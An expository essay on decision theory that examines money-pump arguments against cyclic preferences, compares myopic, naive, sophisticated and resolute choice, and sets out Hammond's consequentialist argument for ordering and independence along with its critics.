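# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice as responses to sequential money pumps

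## How a money pump works, and why judging one trade at a time fails

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows the whole series. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, use money pumps to test preferences. If certain preferences would lead an otherwise rational agent into a sure loss, that seems to count against those preferences. But agents with the same preferences can end up with quite different things after the same offers, because the result also depends on their policy for choosing in sequence. A myopic agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. A resolute agent adopts a plan and sticks to it.

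### The three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the oldest example, from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean can also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers C to A because C pays a lot more, so she pays the dean $20 to swap. She prefers B to C because B carries more prestige for only a little less money, so she pays another $20 to swap again. For the same reason she prefers A to B, and she pays a third $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

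*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the original story and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In it, Mr. S. pays a $25 bribe for each job swap, and the story ends just as the department head proposes a third. The paper's main point did not depend on the bribes. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes held that a rational agent chooses an option to which she prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he prefers one of the others. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show anything about paying for what one could have kept. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

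Later writers did draw the stronger conclusion. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), splits what he calls the orthodox view into two claims: that a trader can exploit anyone with such preferences, and that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. The first could be true and the second false, since a person might have good grounds for preferences that lose them money. Rabinowicz accepts the first and doubts the second. Gustafsson accepts both and uses them to defend expected utility theory, the view that a rational agent ranks risky options by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.

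### Where the circle comes from

An agent strictly prefers A to B (written A ≻ B) if they rank A above B. The candidate's preferences are cyclic: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose a tenant compares three flats on rent, light and distance from work, and prefers one flat to another whenever it does better on at least two of the three criteria. On rent the flats rank A, B, C. On light they rank B, C, A, and on distance C, A, B. Then A beats B on rent and distance, B beats C on rent and light, and C beats A on light and distance. Each criterion alone gives a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the tenant combines them. Gustafsson credits an example with this structure to a 1954 paper by May. Rabinowicz gives an extreme version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which each option beats the next on ninety-nine criteria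 and the last beats the first on ninety-nine as well.

Because majority rule is a crude way to weigh criteria against each other, Rabinowicz adds a case, due to Schumm, in which a much less contentious rule also produces cyclic preferences. There are three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they differ enough, and she prefers one box to another if it is visibly better in one colour and indistinguishable in the other two. The second box is visibly better than the first only in blue, the third is visibly better than the second only in green, and the first is visibly better than the third only in red, so her preferences form a cycle.

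### The Standard Money Pump

The candidate pays at every step, but a pump needs only one charge. Let A− be a souring of A, meaning A with a little less money. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, it prefers A by some margin, so there should be some small sum it would give up to have A rather than B. If the charge is below that sum, then A ≻ A− ≻ B. The agent therefore can't stay safe by never being willing to pay for anything.

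Money here stands in for anything the agent cares about. Gustafsson points out that losing money one does not care about is not irrational, so A− has to be worse than A in some respect that matters to the agent. An agent might also be unwilling to pay even the smallest coin for a trade. For that case, he replaces the certain charge with a chance of being charged, so the exploiter collects only some of the time but still risks nothing.

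A decision tree is a diagram of all possible sequences of choices and chance events, and a choice node is a point in it where the agent chooses. Gustafsson's Standard Money Pump is a tree with three choice nodes and no chance events. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A− in exchange for B. If the agent refuses any offer, the series ends and the agent keeps what it has.

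| Node | The agent holds | The exploiter offers | If the agent refuses | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | it ends with A | it goes on to node 2 with C |
| 2 | C | B | it ends with C | it goes on to node 3 with B |
| 3 | B | A− | it ends with B | it ends with A− |

A plan specifies a choice at each node the agent may reach by following it. The tree contains four plans: refuse at once and keep A, trade once and stop at C, trade twice and stop at B, or trade three times and finish with A−. The agent's preferences are the same at every node.

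At node 1, a myopic agent compares C with A, prefers C, and trades. At node 2 it compares B with C, prefers B, and trades. At node 3 it compares A− with B, prefers A−, and trades again. It has now paid for A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing the first offer.

No single step is a mistake by the agent's own standards, since each time it gave up something for something it liked better. It still ends up with A−, even though it prefers A, because no node offers a choice between those two and a myopic agent compares only the options at the present node. Rabinowicz's version of the pump, in which the exploiter takes a small payment ε at each of the three trades, works the same way provided the payments never add up to enough to reverse a preference. In that version, the agent begins with x and ends with x minus 3ε.

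The loss requires both myopia and cyclic preferences. If a myopic agent has fixed preferences that rank the options from best to worst, every trade it accepts gives it something it prefers, so it can never finish with something worse than it started with. It may miss a better option that it could reach only by first accepting a worse one, but no series of trades it would accept leads from A to A−.

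### A planner who does not look ahead far enough

An obvious remedy is to make the agent look at the whole tree before it starts, which naive choice does up to a point. At each node, a naive agent surveys all the outcomes it could still reach, decides which are worth choosing, and takes the first step towards one of them. It does not ask whether it will later depart from that plan.

In the Standard Money Pump, the naive agent has to choose among A, A−, B and C all at once. The usual rule is to choose an option only if one prefers no other available option to it. With cyclic preferences, this rule eliminates all four, because the agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to both B and A−. Davidson and his co-authors based their case against Mr. S. on this rule.

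Rabinowicz disputes that the rule is compulsory. On his reading, to prefer x to y is to judge that x should be chosen when x and y are the only options, but y may still be worth choosing when there are other options. He calls a cycle benign if at least one option is still worth choosing when all are available, and vicious if none is. The cycle of flats looks benign. Each flat wins one comparison and loses one, and it would be natural to say that the tenant may take any of them.

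Gustafsson therefore gives the naive agent a more forgiving rule, Schwartz's uncovered-choice rule. It drops an option only if some other option beats both that option and everything that option beats. Applying the rule requires knowing how C compares with A−. Since the agent prefers C to A, it presumably also prefers C to a slightly worse A, so let C ≻ A−.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Verdict when all four are available |
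|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, A− | C | stays, because C does not beat B |
| B | C | A, A− | stays, because neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | A, A− | B | stays, because B does not beat A |
| A− | B | A, C | drops out, because A beats it and also beats B |

This looks like the right answer. Under the rule, the agent may aim for A, B or C, but may not pay for A when A is available for free. So the naive agent may set out for B, planning to accept the first two offers and refuse the third.

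It accepts C at node 1, after which no later offer can bring A back. At node 2 the remaining outcomes are A−, B and C, and the agent may still aim for B, so it trades again. At node 3 only B and A− remain. The agent prefers A− to B, so the rule now excludes B. The naive agent abandons its plan and takes A−, although it could have kept A without paying.

At the start, the rule excluded A− only because A was available. By node 2, A is no longer available, A−, B and C form a cycle of their own, and the rule permits all three. The agent could have foreseen this from the tree and its own preferences, but naive choice judges a plan only by how good its outcome would be, without checking whether the agent will carry it out.

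The result is a little weaker than the one for the myopic agent, which has to take all three trades. The naive agent may go through the whole pump, but the uncovered-choice rule would also have let it aim for A and refuse the first offer, or stop at C. The rule forces its choice only at node 3. Gustafsson's choice of rule already favors the naive agent, however. An earlier rule of Schwartz's, which also handles cycles, permits A− even when all four outcomes are available, so a naive agent could plan from the start to pay for A.

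### What the agent has to know

Myopic choice has a good deal in its favor, because real traders seldom see the whole decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man called Alex, who owns a type C computer and has $100 to spend. He prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar to trade up. He receives three unexpected offers, one after another, accepts them all, and ends up with a type C computer and $97.

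It is hard to say what Alex should have done differently at the first offer, since he had no reason to expect a second. If he refused an exchange he liked merely because some stranger might later exploit it, he would have to refuse almost every exchange for the same reason. When someone knows nothing about later choices, treating the present one as if it were the last may be as good a policy as any.

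Losing to somebody who knows more is also not a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson takes this point from Schwartz, and Rabinowicz regards it as trivial. A person with perfectly ordered preferences will sell shares too cheaply to a buyer who has seen tomorrow's accounts, and nobody concludes that the seller's preferences are flawed. The same is true of the dean's victim if she loses $60 only because the dean knew what was coming and she did not.

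The philosopher Frederic Schick turned this into an objection to the money-pump argument as a whole. He wrote in 1986 that a victim who finds out what is going on may refuse an offer and stop the pump. Rabinowicz quotes his line, "He need not act as if he wore blinders." If the pump works only on the uninformed, it shows that ignorance can cost people money but provides no evidence about cyclic preferences.

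Defenders of the argument have accepted the point and added a knowledge condition to the test. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. Rabinowicz requires that it know at least as much as the would-be exploiter, including any plan the exploiter is following. Briggs, whom Gustafsson cites, suggests a slightly different condition, that the exploiter behave as the agent expects. In all these versions, the test concerns what an agent does when it knows the decision tree.

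A myopic agent that knows the full table of offers above will still make the same three trades, because myopic choice ignores later nodes even when the agent knows about them. This makes it a poor policy for an agent that can see ahead, although it is reasonable for one that cannot.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, involves no exploiter and no hidden information. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel exactly alike, but high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try all the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down. Every week he prefers the next setting, because it feels the same and pays better. But he also prefers setting 0 to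 setting 1,000, whatever the money. If he judges each week by itself, he will end in agony with $10 million that he would gladly give back. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, for instance when they keep eating because one more bite never makes a visible difference to their weight.

The knowledge condition also changes what the Standard Money Pump can prove. When a myopic agent loses money in it, the fault could lie in its cyclic preferences or in its way of choosing. To attribute the loss to the preferences, one would have to show that the agent still loses when it chooses well, and in this tree it does not. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that an agent with the same cyclic preferences that foresees its own choice at node 3 trades once, stops at C, and pays nothing. Gustafsson therefore finds the standard version unconvincing as an argument against cyclic preferences, and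 he and Rabinowicz both turn to other trees designed to exploit an agent that uses foresight.

### Where the other policies come from

The idea that an agent might have to take account of its own later choices entered economics through the study of saving. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period of time and gives less weight to enjoyment the further off it is. The consumer makes the plan that seems best today. Strotz asked whether the consumer would keep to that plan if he were free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happened.

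In general, the consumer will not keep to his plan. Strotz showed that he will do so only if the weight he puts on enjoyment t years away has the form kᵗ, where k is a constant. Each year's weight is then always k times the weight of the year before. Seen from 1956, 1958 counts k times as much as 1957, and it still does when 1957 arrives, so he keeps the division he had planned. With weights of any other form, the ratio changes as the dates approach, and so does the best plan.

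A consumer who fails to notice this becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift, who keeps overturning his own plans. One who does notice can respond in two ways. He can precommit by removing some of his future options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples range from Christmas savings clubs to joining the army, and he took his epigraph from the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up. If the consumer cannot precommit, he can use "consistent planning", which means rejecting every plan that he will not follow through and looking for the best of the rest.

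Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces these ideas from Strotz to later authors. Consistent planning is now called sophisticated choice. The economist Robert Pollak distinguished sophisticated from naive agents in 1968, and Peter Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumption in 1976. In this literature, "myopic" and "naive" are used interchangeably for Strotz's unwitting planner, but Gustafsson distinguishes the two terms and credits the notion of naive choice to Pollak's 1968 work and to Hammond. By Gustafsson's definitions, the spendthrift is naive because he plans for the future but fails to foresee that he will drop his plans.

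A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction, working through the decision tree from its last choices to its first. It uses those predictions to make its current choice, and counts a plan as available only if it expects to carry it out.

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice later, in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the plan it judges best at the outset and follows it, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. Unlike Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, a resolute agent remains free to take the tempting option but declines it.

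Lotito works through an example of Hammond's that shows how the policies differ. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is not to take it at all, and his last is addiction. But once he starts, he will be an addict and will prefer continuing to stopping. The naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated chooser sees that he would not stop, rules out that plan, and never starts. The resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would prefer to continue.

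The person in this example goes wrong because his tastes change along the way. In the Standard Money Pump, the agent's tastes stay the same, and it prefers A− to B throughout. By node 3, only its options have changed, since it can no longer have A or C.

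## Hammond's consequentialism: why past choices should not count

When the agent in the Standard Money Pump reaches node 3, it has already given up A and C. The economist Peter Hammond argues that neither those options nor any plan the agent made on the way should affect its choice now. From this and two further premises about decision trees, he concludes that a rational agent cannot have cyclic preferences. Money-pump arguments have the same conclusion, but Hammond's argument doesn't require an exploiter or a payment.

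Hammond wanted a better argument than the money pump. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that his supervisor James Mirrlees had introduced him to the pump, but that it is usually presented without accounting for how an agent who keeps paying gets poorer and may offer less for the next trade. In his 1976 paper on changing tastes, whose abstract appears in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he had found that naive and sophisticated planners are both likely to make choices that fit no preference relation. In 1977 he turned to the economists' habit of treating a whole life as one choice of plan. He asked when such a choice can always be expanded into consistent step-by-step choices, however the steps are arranged. He found that it can if and only if the agent's choices follow an ordering, which ranks all the options from best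 to worst with ties allowed.

Three years later, Hammond realised that the same idea would work in trees with chance events, where it would yield the independence axiom. This axiom holds that if an agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (otherwise Z). Hammond (1988) set out the full argument in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*.

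### Three premises about decision trees

Hammond considers a rule of behaviour that lists the acceptable moves at every choice node. The rule may allow several moves at a node but has to allow at least one, because the agent must do something.

Hammond assumes an unrestricted domain, meaning that the rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose branches end in consequences from a given set. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) reasons that a complete theory should be able to handle any problem that might arise, even a purely hypothetical one. This assumption allows him to construct whatever tree he needs for a proof and require the agent to choose in it.

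Hammond's premise of consistency in subtrees excludes the past. A subtree consists of a node and everything that can follow it. The premise requires the acceptable moves at a node to be the same whether the subtree that begins there is part of a larger tree or stands alone. If β(T, n) is the set of acceptable moves at node n of tree T, and T(n) is the subtree that begins at n, then β(T, n) = β(T(n), n). Hammond calls this "almost tautological". Once the agent has reached n, it faces only T(n), and an earlier recommendation for the larger tree has no force. He adds that if the agent's past resolutions do matter, the description of the consequences should include them and whether the agent honoured them.

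The remaining premise is consequentialism, which Hammond told Mongin does "by far the most work". Let F(T) be the set of outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that the agent could bring about by following some plan in decision tree T. Let Φ(T) be the subset that acceptable behaviour can bring about. Hammond requires that Φ(T) = Φ(T′) whenever F(T) = F(T′). Two trees with the same available consequences must therefore have the same acceptable consequences, even if one tree is a single choice and the other a long series. There must then be one choice function C that picks the acceptable members of any set of available consequences, whatever the shape of the tree.

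In ethics, consequentialism is the doctrine that the goodness of an act's consequences determines whether the act is right. Hammond's premise of the same name concerns how an agent's choices in one decision tree relate to its choices in another. It does not specify which consequences are good, or for whom. A miser who cares only about his own savings can satisfy it, and so can a person who refuses to break promises, provided that a broken promise counts as one of the consequences. Hammond also uses the premise to argue for a form of utilitarianism, but that argument needs several more assumptions.

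### Why the premises exclude a cycle

Suppose an agent has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where X ≻ Y means that the agent may choose only X when only X and Y are available. When all three options are available, the agent's choice rule has to allow at least one of them, so suppose it allows A.

C beats A, so Hammond builds a tree in which the agent can get A only by choosing it over C. At the first node the agent either takes B or moves on to a second node, where it chooses between A and C. This tree offers the same three options as the single choice, so by consequentialism A must be among its acceptable results. Choosing A at the second node must therefore be acceptable. But consistency in subtrees requires the agent to choose there as it would if nothing had come before, and when the choice is just between A and C, it may choose only C. So the rule cannot allow A.

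Starting with B or C instead leads to the same result.

| Suppose the rule allows | It loses to | At the first node, the agent can take | If it moves on, it chooses between | There it may choose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | A and C | C |
| B | A | C | A and B | A |
| C | B | A | B and C | B |

The rule cannot allow any of the three, but it has to allow something. No agent with a cycle can satisfy all the premises.

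The argument also applies to the cycles that Rabinowicz calls benign. Suppose the tenant would accept flat A when all three flats are available. A letting agent tells her that flat B goes to someone else unless she signs today, and that she can decide between A and C tomorrow. She lets B go, and the next day she takes C because she prefers it to A. To justify taking A instead, she would have to cite B, which she can no longer rent. Hammond's premises rule out Rabinowicz's defence of such cycles, because a suitable decision tree can turn any choice from a larger set into a two-way choice at the end.

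The same kind of tree can be used to show that preferences form a full ordering, as well as that they contain no cycles. X ≿ Y means that the agent may choose X when only X and Y are available. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) outlines a proof, adapted from the 1988 paper, that relies on two facts. First, if X is acceptable in a larger set that also contains Y, then X ≿ Y, because a tree can leave the choice between X and Y until last. Second, if X is acceptable in that set and Y ≿ X, then Y is also acceptable in it, because the agent may move on to the last node and may choose Y there.

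Now suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, and the agent can choose any of the three. If Z is acceptable, so is Y, and if Y is acceptable, so is X. Since at least one of them is acceptable, X must be. So X ≿ Z, which means that ≿ is transitive.

Hammond also concludes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that the agent ranks any two options or treats them as equal. This conclusion is weaker than it seems. Someone who cannot compare a career in law with one in music must still do something, and if either choice is acceptable, Hammond's definitions count her as indifferent between them, whether or not she judges the careers to be equally good.

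### Putting the choice behind a chance event

Hammond's argument for the independence axiom uses a tree that begins with a chance event. An example is a raffle in which one ticket in four wins. The winner chooses between a weekend in Rome (X) and a weekend in Paris (Y), and everyone else gets a book token (Z). The organiser could instead ask each entrant to name a prize on the entry form and leave the winner no further choice.

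In the version where the winner chooses afterwards, an entrant has two plans. One gives a 1/4 chance of Rome and otherwise the token. The other gives a 1/4 chance of Paris and otherwise the token. Call these lotteries L(X) and L(Y). The entry form offers the same two lotteries, so consequentialism requires the same result in both versions. A winner who gets to choose afterwards faces nothing but Rome or Paris. By consistency in subtrees, she must choose as she would if someone simply offered her the two trips. So if she may choose Rome over Paris outright, she may also write Rome on the form, and the reverse holds too. In general, for any probability p above zero:

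X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z.

The probability of winning the raffle has to be above zero. If nobody could win, both plans would give the token for certain, and an agent that judged plans by their consequences would have to accept both. The same reasoning, applied to the choice between Rome and Paris, would make the agent indifferent between any two things. Hammond therefore removes branches with zero probability.

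Few people would be troubled by the raffle, but they may be troubled when X is a sure sum of money and Y is a gamble. A person can like certainty enough to take X when it is offered outright, yet switch to Y when both depend on a draw, as in the problem Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Mongin records Hammond's view that theories which drop independence may describe most people's choices accurately, but Hammond disputes the claim that such choices are rational.

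His three premises alone do not imply expected utility theory. Suppose someone wants above all to minimise the probability of dying, and considers the probability of a holiday only to break ties. Hammond gives an example with this structure. These preferences are a proper ordering, and they satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks every difference between them by the same factor. But no utility function can represent them. If death were worse than staying at home by some finite amount of utility, a small enough risk of death would be worth running for a good enough chance of a holiday.

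Roughly, continuity requires that if a choice stays acceptable while the probabilities in a tree approach certain values, it is also acceptable at those values. This excludes a person who always minimises her risk of death and considers other outcomes only when the risks are equal. Suppose one option has a 10 percent risk of death and otherwise gives her a weekend at home, while another has a slightly higher risk and otherwise gives her a holiday. She picks the weekend at home however small the extra risk is, but once the risks are equal she accepts only the holiday. Without such jumps, there is a function v that gives each outcome y a value, and the agent ranks every lottery by its average value, U = Σ p(y)v(y), where p(y) is the probability of y. Only the zero point and the unit of v are arbitrary.

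### McClennen's four links

McClennen, who developed resolute choice, separates Hammond's premises. In *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen (1990) argues that Hammond's principle commits him to a framework closely related to McClennen's own, which has four separate conditions. In the raffle, these conditions connect the outright choice of X over Y, step by step, to the choice of L(X) over L(Y).

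Separability requires the winner to choose as if the raffle had never taken place, so her choice must match the one she would make outright. Dynamic consistency requires her choice to match the plan she judged best before the draw. A third condition requires her to choose the same plan whether she chooses step by step or all at once, as on the entry form. The last, reduction, requires her to judge a plan chosen all at once only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An agent that satisfies all four and prefers X to Y must prefer L(X) to L(Y).

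Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but L(Y) to L(X). If it can choose between X and Y later, its preference for X conflicts with its earlier preference for L(Y). Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice handle this conflict differently.

| Condition | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Separability | A resolute agent plans to take Y if it wins, and does so, although it would take X if someone offered X and Y outright. |
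| Dynamic consistency | A naive agent plans to take Y, wins, and takes X. |
| Agreement between choosing at once and step by step | A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take X and so counts on L(X), although it would write Y on the entry form. |
| Reduction | An agent that enjoys suspense ranks two plans differently because one of them reveals the result later, although the odds are the same. |

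The agent that enjoys suspense comes from a model by the economists Kreps and Porteus. In *Time, Hope, and Independence*, Faria (2016) uses the model to represent hope, understood as a wish to leave a question open for longer. She shows that such an agent can still follow tomorrow the plan it would choose today. It gives up only a reduction condition, and she thinks giving it up is reasonable in some contexts.

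Hammond's own premises group these conditions differently. Consistency in subtrees covers separability, and it does not allow plan and action to differ, because Hammond considers only what the agent may actually do at each node. Consequentialism covers reduction and the agreement between the two ways of choosing. McClennen finds both conditions in Hammond's remarks, especially in the claim that the structure of the tree must not affect the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

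Someone can reject independence and still accept that preferences form an ordering. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, extends the results of Hammond and McClennen and shows that different requirements on dynamic choice justify the two. Hammond's trees suggest why a person might accept ordering but doubt independence. The argument against cycles requires the agent to disregard an option it refused, while the raffle requires it to disregard a book token it would have received if the draw had gone otherwise. A tenant might agree to disregard the flat she turned down and still think that it matters how much risk she ran to win a prize.

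### Separability without the rest

Decision-tree separability is the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. This principle alone rules out counting past choices. An agent that accepts it cannot treat having turned down B as a reason to stick with A, or the mere fact that it made a plan as a reason to follow it. The principle is weaker than Hammond's full set of premises, since it does not require trees of different shapes to lead to the same result.

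The three trees in the table of cycles show the difference when a sophisticated agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A faces them. If the tree offers B first, the agent predicts that it would later choose C over A, so it takes B, which it prefers to C. If the tree offers C first, it predicts that it would later choose A over B, so it takes C, which it prefers to A. If the tree offers A first, it predicts that it would later choose B over C, so it takes A, which it prefers to B. The agent never violates separability, because at every node it considers only what lies ahead. But it violates consequentialism, because its choice from the same three options depends on the order in which they appear.

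Separability alone is therefore not enough to exclude cyclic preferences. This agent has cyclic preferences and looks only forward, yet it pays nothing in any of these trees. A critic of cyclic preferences who accepts separability but not the irrelevance of tree shape still has to show that looking forward can leave such an agent worse off.

A related gap appears in choices under uncertainty, where economists often use "consequentialism" in a narrower sense, close to separability. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker 1998) defines it as choosing at each node independently of the risks forgone in the past. Its example is a firm that picks a production method, learns whether its unit costs are high or low, and then decides on marketing. If costs are high, the marketing decision must not depend on what the firm would have earned with low costs.

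Sarin and Wakker then consider a decision maker who uses several sets of probabilities and judges each strategy by the least favourable set. They prove that, in such a tree, this decision maker can carry out its plans, ignore forgone risks and use the same kind of evaluation throughout without maximising expected utility. They do not rule out that it would evaluate the options differently if the events came in another order, a difference that Hammond's consequentialism would not permit.

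### Regret in place of consistency

Hammond returned to the argument in 2022 and based it on regret, using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realises that he has made a mistake.

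Hammond uses "regret" to mean regret over a mistake that the agent could have recognised beforehand. He sets aside the disappointment of losing a reasonable bet and the feeling of regret, which he would treat as one more consequence. For any set F of available consequences, let R(F) be those the agent would regret in this sense. The rest form the choice set, C(F) = F \ R(F), which must never be empty. Hammond takes the agent's verdicts on pairs of options and asks whether some rule of behaviour for all finite trees would always avoid predictable regret. If one exists, he calls the verdicts "prerational". He proves that verdicts are prerational if and only if they form an ordering, satisfy independence, and obey a similar principle for events without given probabilities.

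Hammond also treats plans more explicitly in this paper than before. He allows the agent to form a new plan at every node and accepts that these plans will typically conflict. He counts only the first move of each current plan as actual behaviour, because the agent may revise the rest before acting on it. Each new plan depends only on the subtree ahead, so behaviour is consistent in subtrees by construction.

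This changes the motivation more than the logic. Each choice set determines a set of regrettable consequences, and vice versa, so Hammond could state the whole theorem without mentioning regret. The theorem still requires the result to depend only on what is available, at every node and in every tree. An agent that treats an old plan as binding falls outside the definition of behaviour from the start, so the theorem cannot give it a reason to stop doing so.

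Savage's example is persuasive because the buyer changes his own mind, but an agent with cyclic preferences might hear Hammond's whole argument and regret nothing. Hammond is responding to the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who defines behaviour as irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. By that definition, an agent who regrets nothing would not be irrational, and some people could drop the independence axiom and still be rational.

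### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Someone who violates independence typically cares about more than what she can still get, such as the risks she has run or a plan she has made. Consistency in subtrees requires her to ignore such things, and consequentialism requires her to ignore how the tree presents her options. It will seem to her that Hammond's premises already contain his conclusion.

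The charge that the argument is plainly circular goes too far. None of the premises mentions mixing lotteries, and a person could accept each of them before noticing that together they imply independence, as happens with many valid arguments. But such an argument can only show that one has to give something up, and a person who is more confident of her preferences than of the premises can reject a premise.

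Hammond replies by widening the notion of a consequence. If it matters to the agent that it turned down B, kept a resolution or ran a risk, then that fact is itself a consequence and belongs in the description of the outcome at the end of the branch. He gives a similar answer to the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that judging acts by their consequences can leave something out even on a very broad view of consequences. Hammond's answer is that one can always broaden the view further. He concedes that this makes consequentialism a tautology until somebody specifies which consequences count, and he would rather have the debate about that specification.

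This reply protects Hammond's premise but weakens his proofs. Suppose the tenant minds having let flat B go, so that she prefers A to C after refusing B, although she prefers C to A when she has refused nothing. On the broad view, her options at the second node are A-after-refusing-B and C-after-refusing-B, so her preference for C over A does not settle what she should do there. The contradiction disappears, and the proof no longer rules out her preference cycle. Hammond cannot restore the contradiction by attaching A-after-refusing-B to a tree in which B was never offered, because no such tree is logically possible. His derivations work only if the same consequence can occur in trees with different histories, which a person who cares about the history denies.

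Another reason Faria resists the broad view is that she thinks hope attaches to an action as a whole, because it depends on several outcomes being possible together. A theory that includes hope in the description of each separate outcome obscures this. She prefers a richer model with simpler outcomes, though she concedes that one can always redescribe the outcomes to save the orthodox theory, and she does not think any argument can fully refute this practice.

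Hammond has two worries about those who give the past its own weight, among whom he counts McClennen and, more tentatively, the economist Mark Machina. The first, as he puts it to Mongin, is that they treat a subtree as a different kind of problem from a tree that stands alone. The second is that if they may do this when there is risk, it seems they may also do it when there is none. His argument for an ordering would then fail too, although McClennen and Machina both take an ordering for granted. Cubitt's result gives them a partial reply, since the requirements that support an ordering are not the ones that support independence, but they would still have to explain why they accept the requirements for an ordering.

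Hammond's other, practical worry is that if the past can count, nobody can tell what an agent should do at a node without knowing how the agent got there, including what it had resolved to do. He thinks a theory that lets the past count would need an account of past resolutions, and possibly a richer set of consequences that includes keeping or breaking them.

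## Sophisticated choice: predicting one's own later choices

Hammond's premises don't settle whether an agent with cyclic preferences will lose anything if it considers only what lies ahead. Such an agent loses nothing in the Standard Money Pump, where it starts with A and the exploiter offers it C, then B, then A−, stopping if it refuses an offer.

At node 3 the agent would hold B. It prefers A− to B, so it predicts that it would trade. At node 2 it would hold C and could swap it for B. It prefers B to C, but it knows that it would then trade B for A−. It prefers C to A−, so it predicts that it would refuse the swap. At node 1 it can therefore keep A or end with C. It prefers C, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

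The candidate with the three contracts could have reasoned the same way if she had known the dean's plans. She would have paid $20 for the assistant professorship and then stopped, because the next swap would have led her back to the full professorship, $60 poorer.

This solution relies on the agent preferring C to A−. Rabinowicz also considers an agent that prefers A− to C. That agent would trade at nodes 2 and 3, so accepting the first offer would lead it to A−. Since it prefers A to A−, it refuses the first offer and keeps A.

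### Why the agent never completes a round

Rabinowicz proves that no pump of this kind can get a sophisticated agent to trade all the way around the cycle, no matter how many options the cycle contains or how many rounds the exploiter has planned. Suppose the cycle has n options, x₁ to xₙ. The agent starts with x₁ and pays a small sum ε for each trade.

The agent can't end up worse off than it began, because it can keep x₁ by refusing the first offer and it correctly predicts where accepting would lead. If it accepts, it must prefer that result to x₁.

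The sophisticated agent also stops before completing a round. Suppose instead that it would make m trades, where m is at least n. It would end with some option xᵢ, having paid m times. But it already held xᵢ in the first round, after only i − 1 payments, and could have kept it by refusing the next offer. Since i − 1 is less than m, refusing would have left it with the same option and more money. An agent that foresaw this would have refused, so it can't make m trades. In a cycle of three, for instance, an agent that would finish with B in the second round could have stopped at B in the first, three payments earlier.

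Both arguments depend on the rule that a refusal ends the series. McClennen in 1990 and Rabinowicz in 1995 concluded from trees with this rule that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. In 1997, Rabinowicz found that changing the rule removes this protection.

### An exploiter who repeats the offer

In Rabinowicz's new pump, a persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer at the next stage. The agent knows that there are exactly three stages. The exploiter offers C when the agent holds A, B when it holds C, and A− when it holds B.

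The final result depends only on how many offers the agent accepts. It ends up with A if it accepts none, C if it accepts one, B if it accepts two, and A− if it accepts all three. The table shows how to solve the tree from the last stage to the first, using the version with a single payment.

| Stage | The agent holds | If it accepts, it ends with | If it refuses, it ends with | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
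| 3 | B | A− | B | accept |
| 3 | C | B | C | accept |
| 3 | A | C | A | accept |
| 2 | C | A− | B | accept |
| 2 | A | B | C | accept |
| 1 | A | A− | B | accept |

Stage 3 is the last offer, so the agent takes what it prefers. At stage 2 it knows it will accept at stage 3. If it holds C, accepting now leads to B and then to A−, while refusing leads to B. It prefers A−, so it accepts. At stage 1 it knows it will accept both later offers whatever it does now, so it is again choosing between A− and B. It accepts all three offers and pays for A, which it could have kept by refusing all three.

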